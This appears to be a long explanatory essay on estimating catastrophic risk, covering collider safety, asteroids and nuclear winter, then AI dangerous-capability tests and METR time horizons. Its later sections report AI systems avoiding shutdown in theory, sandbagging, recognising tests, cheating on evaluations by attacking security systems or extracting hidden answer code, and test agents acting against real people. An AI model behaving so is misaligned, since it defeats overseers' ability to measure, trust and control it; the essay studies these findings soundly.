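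Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the test to show that structural error can occur in a serious experiment, in a hard science, with known high stakes. They argue that a calculated risk is only the probability of a catastrophe if the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The risk that matters is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

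Their example is a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The first row of this table gives their example, and the others vary the numbers.

| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
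|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

Once the calculated risk is tiny, reducing it further barely lowers the overall risk, because the argument behind the calculation may be wrong. Only a more reliable argument, or a reason to expect safety even if the argument fails, would lower the overall risk much. When the calculated risk is 10%, allowing for a flawed argument makes little difference.

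The chance of a serious flaw in a paper is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and retractions catch only some errors.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. That is true in general, but a risk of one in a billion can rise by far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion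 risk still rises to about one in ten million.

The weak point is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't create the danger, so an error in the 1946 calculation would not make the air flammable. But Castle Bravo shows how large a safety margin needs to be. Its yield was two to four times the prediction, and an error of that size would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6 if the 1946 assumptions had been best guesses instead of exaggerations.

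### Black holes from particle colliders

Particle physicists have faced this problem twice. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it would create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the risk over the collider's ten-year life. The bounds ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions.

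Kent objected to how physicists presented such numbers. In an early version of their paper, Busza and colleagues said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew the phrase after his criticism. Even the later bound of 1 in 100,000 is compatible with an expected 60,000 deaths. Kent stressed that a bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the real risk could be zero. But a bound this weak could not reassure anyone by itself, and physicists had to rely on theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist.

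Another safety paper put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance that the argument fails. The argument did contain a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom identified in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on planets that have survived. They corrected for this and obtained a bound of one in a trillion per year.

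The second debate was about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Some theories with extra dimensions of space predict that the collider could make microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, began with the standard reason not to worry, that such a black hole should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has observed this evaporation, so they assumed that it doesn't happen and asked what would follow.

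Cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, so they would already have made stable black holes if these were possible. Most would start with an electric charge, which would slow them until they stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. This argument would fail only if the black holes lost their charge without evaporating, although both processes follow from similar quantum principles.

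If a black hole made by a cosmic ray lost its electric charge, it would fly straight through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival would therefore be weak evidence that the collider is safe. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, could stop even the fast black holes.

How quickly a trapped black hole would grow depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no distance leaves the Earth in danger. Giddings and Mangano also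 assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far larger. The table above supports the objection. The layers of the argument are more reassuring than the number, because each one is a backup if the one before it fails. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. These three share some physics, however, so they are not fully independent.

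Ord and colleagues praised this structure but wanted more analysis before the collider started. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming a figure that low. The survival of the dense stars seems to provide one, at least for black holes. A distant white dwarf could have disappeared without killing anyone on Earth, so its survival isn't subject to the bias that Tegmark and Bostrom identified.

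### Counting asteroids

Astronomers reduced the uncertainty about large asteroids by finding them. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than 1 km across, roughly the size that could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, some 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 and estimates that 50 are still to be found, so about 95% are now known. None of the known ones is a current threat, according to Spacewatch, an asteroid survey at the University of Arizona.

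Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed from how often they find ones they already know. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 95% complete, provided the missing ones are no harder to see. Each discovery is also lasting progress, because astronomers can project an asteroid's orbit for decades. The catalogue does not cover comets arriving from the outer solar system.

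The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. NASA lists 11,373 that are more than 140 metres across and estimates that 14,000 remain undiscovered, so astronomers have found about 45%. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the share at about 40% in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* gives a figure of about 30% for asteroids between 100 and 300 metres across. One of these could devastate a city or region but would not cause a global catastrophe.

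### Why nuclear winter stayed open

In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze much of the world after a nuclear war. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), larger studies later in the decade moderated the most extreme forecasts but supported the general conclusion. Since 2007 researchers have also studied how smaller nuclear wars, such as one between India and Pakistan, would affect the climate.

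Most studies find that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet substantially. Soot lower down falls or washes out within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years. The dispute is about how much soot would get that high.

- **Fuel:** Nobody has good maps of how much burnable material modern cities contain. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed, and it is unclear how well rubble burns.
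- **Soot:** The amount and type of soot depend on what burns. Black soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the smoke higher, but the proportion of black soot is very uncertain.
- **Height:** Many small fires can merge into a firestorm with a strong updraught, or they can spread as a line of flame in the wind, which lifts smoke less. Rain may also remove much of the soot on the way up, and most models of rising smoke leave this out.

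These choices explain much of the conflict between simulations. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues assumed that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would send 5 million tonnes of soot high into the atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by about 1.25 °C. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves, using a suburb of Atlanta as a stand-in for the targets. Most of their smoke stayed low, and the climate hardly changed. Robock's group objected that the suburb had too little fuel to represent a dense city. In 2020 researchers at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that either result was possible, depending on the fuel.

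The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, did not choose between the two sides. The committee ran no simulations and concluded that modelling so far was insufficient and poorly organised. It recommended that research groups run different models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do, and suggested scenarios of 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals.

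The National Academies also warned that uncertainty accumulates along the chain from explosion to famine. Suppose the amount of soot that stays high in the atmosphere is the product of five quantities: the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of fuel that becomes soot, the share of soot that rises high enough, and the share of that soot that rain doesn't wash out. If the estimate of each could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. A central estimate of 5 million tonnes would then have a range of about 1 to 24 million. Knowing one of the five quantities exactly would narrow the range only to between 1.25 and 20 million.

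Divisions between institutions may also have slowed agreement. Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly supported the theory and those at the weapons laboratories have mostly criticised it, and he blames the laboratories for not working with the others. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs those laboratories, also funded the National Academies study. But the Livermore result of 2020 does not clearly belong to either side, and the gaps in knowledge about fuel and smoke are real regardless of who points them out. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

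### What the settled questions had in common

| Question | Are the routes to disaster known? | Margin | Natural experiment | Does the object change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Nearly all | Wide for any real bomb | None close | No |
| Collider black holes | Not fully | Wide | Cosmic rays hitting dense stars | No |
| Large asteroids | Yes, apart from comets | About 95% found | Not needed | Only predictably |
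| Nuclear winter | Mostly, but not their size | None agreed | Volcanoes and large fires, both imperfect | Yes, as cities and arsenals do |

A natural experiment is the most valuable of these features because it can rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Dense stars have survived high-energy collisions, including any effects missing from the theory. Physicists had no such experiment for atmospheric ignition, so they needed a nearly complete list of reactions. They could draw one up because air has few ingredients and only some of their reactions release enough energy.

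A wide margin also makes precision unnecessary. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to know that nitrogen could not fuse readily enough to ignite the atmosphere, so they did not need its exact fusion rate. For nuclear winter, the plausible amounts of soot range from harmless to disastrous, so the exact amount matters. Estimates of climate sensitivity were hard to narrow for much the same reason.

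### Can theory settle the question for AI?

AI has none of these advantages. People can list ways in which an AI system might cause a catastrophe, but a system more capable than they are might find others. No calculation shows a wide margin between AI systems and a known threshold for catastrophe, and developers keep replacing the systems. The closest natural experiment is the rise of humans, which went badly for many other species, but it is a single case, and human minds originated very differently from AI systems.

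Some researchers have tried to prove general results anyway, including on whether an AI system would tend to seek power whatever its goal. Suppose a system can either let someone switch it off, or stay on and then choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best for its goal, staying on is the best choice three times in four. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, staying on is best 99 times in 100.

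In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for a broad class of simplified environments. For most possible goals, the best strategy keeps options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem is sound, but it concerns perfect strategies and counts across all possible goals, whereas training produces imperfect systems and developers do not pick goals at random. Turner has since warned against using the result as evidence about trained systems. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined agents with random desires and found some bias towards keeping options open, but he thought it supported predictions of catastrophe only weakly. These results give a reason to take the danger seriously, but they do not establish whether its probability is high or low.

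Other researchers hope to prove that particular systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier would check a proof that the system's actions avoid those outcomes in the model, or keep their probability below a set limit. Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), reply that such a proof applies only to the model, and that nobody can model people, biology or society accurately enough.

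The formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows how much this criticism matters. Suppose a proof limits the risk to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand. Software can check every line of a proof, which nearly eliminates errors of calculation, but the Castle Bravo error was in the model. Unlike a particle collider, an AI system might also make such errors more dangerous, because a system that searches for the best plan may favour plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

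Proponents can answer that a model does not need to predict everything, because its builders can assume the worst case wherever they are uncertain, as Giddings and Mangano did. That could work for narrow guarantees, such as a proof that a program cannot send data outside a certain network. It is much harder when the system advises people or runs experiments, because the worst possible result of a piece of advice is very bad, and a proof that assumed it would rule out nearly all useful work.

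AI also differs from the collider in the size of the claimed risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the usual objection to worrying about minute probabilities does not apply. The estimates come from expert judgement and are contested, but the paper argues that people have to use such rough estimates when doing nothing is itself a choice. If the estimate is 10%, the chance of a hidden flaw in a calculation adds almost nothing to it. Evidence strong enough to change that estimate would help, and developers mostly rely on testing the systems they build to get it.

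## What dangerous-capability tests can and cannot settle

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well an AI system performs a task that resembles part of a harmful act. AI companies and some outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests before a model is released. The results help the companies decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

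### How testers build an evaluation

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. One threat model in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report it published with the AI model) concerns people with a basic technical education who want to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. An AI model that could significantly help them has what Anthropic calls CB-1 capabilities.

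A direct test would mean making a weapon, so testers choose proxy tasks, which are safer but should require similar abilities. Anthropic used two long virology exercises, a set of virology questions with images, and a DNA design task. Testers then try to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or training, which is called elicitation. Refusals were lowering some scores, so Anthropic took those scores from an earlier version of the model without safeguards, though that version also refused occasionally.

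The testers also need a threshold for each task, a score above which they consider the result notable.

| Task | Notable result | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology exercises | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA design | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Finally, Anthropic decided that the model might have CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching protections, which include filters that monitor conversations and security against theft of the model.

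Every step depends on judgement, and the proxy tasks are often the weakest part. Anthropic doubts its own DNA task because the automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not work. It plans to drop the task.

### What a success and a failure show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, the testers learn only that their own efforts didn't bring the ability out.

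In one test of whether models could exploit a common type of software flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several. Anyone who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

Bayes' rule shows how much a model's failure on a test should reassure the testers. Suppose they begin with an even chance that the model has some dangerous ability. One genuine success shows that it does. After a failure, the remaining chance depends on how likely the test was to bring out the ability if the model had it.

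| Chance that the test reveals an existing ability | Chance of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

A model's failure on a test can therefore be strong evidence that it lacks the capability, but only if the elicitation was very good, and testers have no reliable way to measure how good it was.

Successes need checking too, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the company's model Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, the company built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor.

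### What a clean record proves

Some tests look for behaviour that occurs only occasionally, such as giving help that the model normally refuses. If the behaviour has probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good except when *n* is small.

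| Runs without an event | 95% upper bound | Events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to distinguish zero from 1%. Some of the behaviour that worries developers is much rarer than 1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that when the company monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have at least a 97% chance of finding none.

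Even this bound fails in real use, because it assumes that future uses will resemble the test runs, and some won't. Suppose one use in a thousand is of a kind the testers never tried, and the model gives dangerous help in half of those cases. A million uses would then produce about 500 dangerous responses, however many clean runs the testers recorded.

The runs may not be independent either. If 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times, and a model always behaves the same way on the same task, the testers have only 30 observations and an upper bound of about 10%. Attackers also choose their requests and try again when they fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, or more if they learn from their failures.

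### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testers can avoid some of the trouble with proxy tasks by watching people use AI for the real work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

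For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

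Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the main comparison provides little evidence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

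They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect or a doubling. AI systems of mid-2025 are unlikely to have multiplied the average novice's chance of success on such a task by more than about 2.6.

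That is useful to know because earlier fears rested largely on written tests in which models outperformed experts. The novices often could not turn the models' knowledge into working experiments. The models frequently gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial doesn't rule out a large effect for experts, for unusually able novices, or for people using later models and specialised tools. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Better use of the same models might also have helped, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. However, participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have changed the result. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and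 it didn't require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's network tests show how quickly a model's failure can stop being good evidence of what AI can't do. The institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

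In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

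Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves computers that control industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at such attacks, because the model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office systems. AISI also wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended networks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* misreported this uncertainty as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

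By May, AISI had received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These rates are rough because each comes from only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and two equally capable models could differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The results for Cooling Tower are more informative, because the first success proved an ability that the earlier failure had not ruled out.

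Results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. In both months, models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, but this understates what models can do.

Neither simulation had defenders, so success was easier than in a real attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compared simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. Attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases without defenders and in 0–55% with them.

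AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a badly configured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI nonetheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

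### Treating a threshold as crossed

Tests rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, so developers have begun to act before they know whether a model has it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons, and released it under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Its 2026 cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 say that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic treats both models as if they do, and its *Transparency Hub* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

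OpenAI took a similar step with Astra. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development as well if a model reaches "Critical". For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

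On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached this level. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, work on the model would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

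The same reasoning applies as for the precaution that cost 2 and prevented a loss of 100, which was worthwhile even after a reassuring test. When elicitation was 95% reliable, a test that did not find the ability still left a 5% chance that it existed. Safeguards with the same cost and benefit are worthwhile when that chance is above 2%. Users bear part of the burden, and OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work.

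This approach makes decisions depend less on uncertain evidence, but the uncertainty remains. Anthropic says in its Opus 5 card that once the right safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. That is sensible for Anthropic's own decision, but it means less published evidence for anyone hoping that tests will gradually reveal how large the danger is.

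Developers don't apply the same caution to every threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with 4 comparable to help from a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold but still restricted access to some biology research. In June, it had called the same judgement about the previous model much less clear than before, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of that model's card.

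An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not meet CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. The conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, and no outside group had checked the biological and chemical findings. The review also says that one automated test may not have drawn out the model's full abilities, and estimates that human participants in that test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

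### Early warning or proof of safety?

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can warn of danger and give governments a shared basis for decisions. They also think tests can in principle assess whether people could misuse an existing model, provided the testers are better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities. Testers have one advantage over attackers because they can use versions without safeguards, but they lose it if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

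Their main claim is that tests cannot show that a system is safe. They give three reasons that more testing would not remove:

- **Future models:** Developers hope to see weaker versions of a dangerous ability first, but the warning signs may appear at the same time as the ability itself.
- **Autonomous systems:** An AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. It might also deliberately do badly on a test.
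- **Unknown dangers:** Testers look only for the threats they have thought of.

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper, concludes that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that development should halt if the developers cannot.

Events since then support both halves of the argument. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical in September. That gave about seven months' notice, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its protections. On Zero Energy, however, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so that test alone would have given no warning.

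Measuring partial progress can help. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed half the steps on average, which suggested that full success might not be far off. Partial scores would not help with an ability that appears all at once.

However, failing a test by a wide margin can be strong evidence of inability, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they say that failure is not. AISI notes that two years before its April tests, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. It would have been reasonable to infer that none of them could carry out a 32-step attack, even with much better tools, just as a wide margin made the exact fusion rate of nitrogen unimportant. This inference weakens as models approach the threshold, which is when developers most need it.

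Realistic testing is also dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests, and that by October it had tightened internet access and resumed most of its work. Tighter controls make the tests safer, but the tests may then miss an ability the agents have.

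### Capability, propensity and society's response

Whether an AI system causes a catastrophe depends on its capability, its propensity (what it tends to do when it has the chance), and how well society prevents or limits the damage. Dangerous-capability tests mainly measure capability.

Some tests do measure propensity. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but like the clean records described earlier, Astra's result only sets an upper bound on how often it would try, and that bound depends on the number of runs. Barnett and Thiergart add that such traps can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

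Society's response is even harder to test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, recounts sceptics' argument that the danger from Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 had similar cyber abilities and its release brought no catastrophe. This does show that an ability does not automatically lead to disaster. But a few quiet months with one set of safeguards and attackers are weak evidence about later months, when both may differ.

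The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was similarly careful about Zero Energy. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The same model could therefore be a manageable threat or a serious one, depending on whether an organisation follows this advice.

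## Evidence about AI systems that are replaced within months

An organisation that prepares for the attacks today's AI models can carry out may face a stronger model before it has finished. Climate scientists have been estimating the same quantity since 1979, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so a researcher's finding about one model may not hold for the next. Researchers also cannot yet test the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe, because those systems do not exist.

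### Learning about something that keeps changing

In the earlier example of slow learning, the true value stayed still and the range of credible answers kept narrowing. Suppose instead that the true value moves by a random amount between observations. Let *q* be the standard deviation of these moves and *r* the noise in each observation. Every observation adds information, but every move makes the older observations less relevant. The observer's standard deviation eventually settles at *s*, where

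*s*² = (√(*q*⁴ + 4*q*²*r*²) − *q*²) / 2.

| Typical move (*q*) | Final uncertainty with noise of 3 | Final uncertainty with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps falling | Keeps falling |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.27 |

The observer started with an uncertainty of 1. With noisy observations and moves of 0.5, their uncertainty stays slightly above 1 however much more they study. A more accurate instrument helps a great deal. A predictable trend also helps a great deal, because only the unpredictable part of each move adds to the uncertainty. The hope of learning quickly about AI depends on having both an accurate instrument and a predictable trend.

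### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to find a trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

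*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ),

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *H*. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and a model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

This scale was meant to outlast ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models master each benchmark too soon for its scores to form a long trend, and that scores on the next one aren't comparable. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is a recent example. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, Epoch corrected some of the problems and then declared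 the set saturated, meaning that the best models found it too easy for their scores to distinguish them.

METR then ran out of sufficiently hard tasks in the same way. Most of its tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. METR (2026) had already enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and this alone changed the results.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the new tasks (minutes) | 95% interval on the new tasks |
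|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR warned that it considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

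The scale failed more seriously in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
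| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

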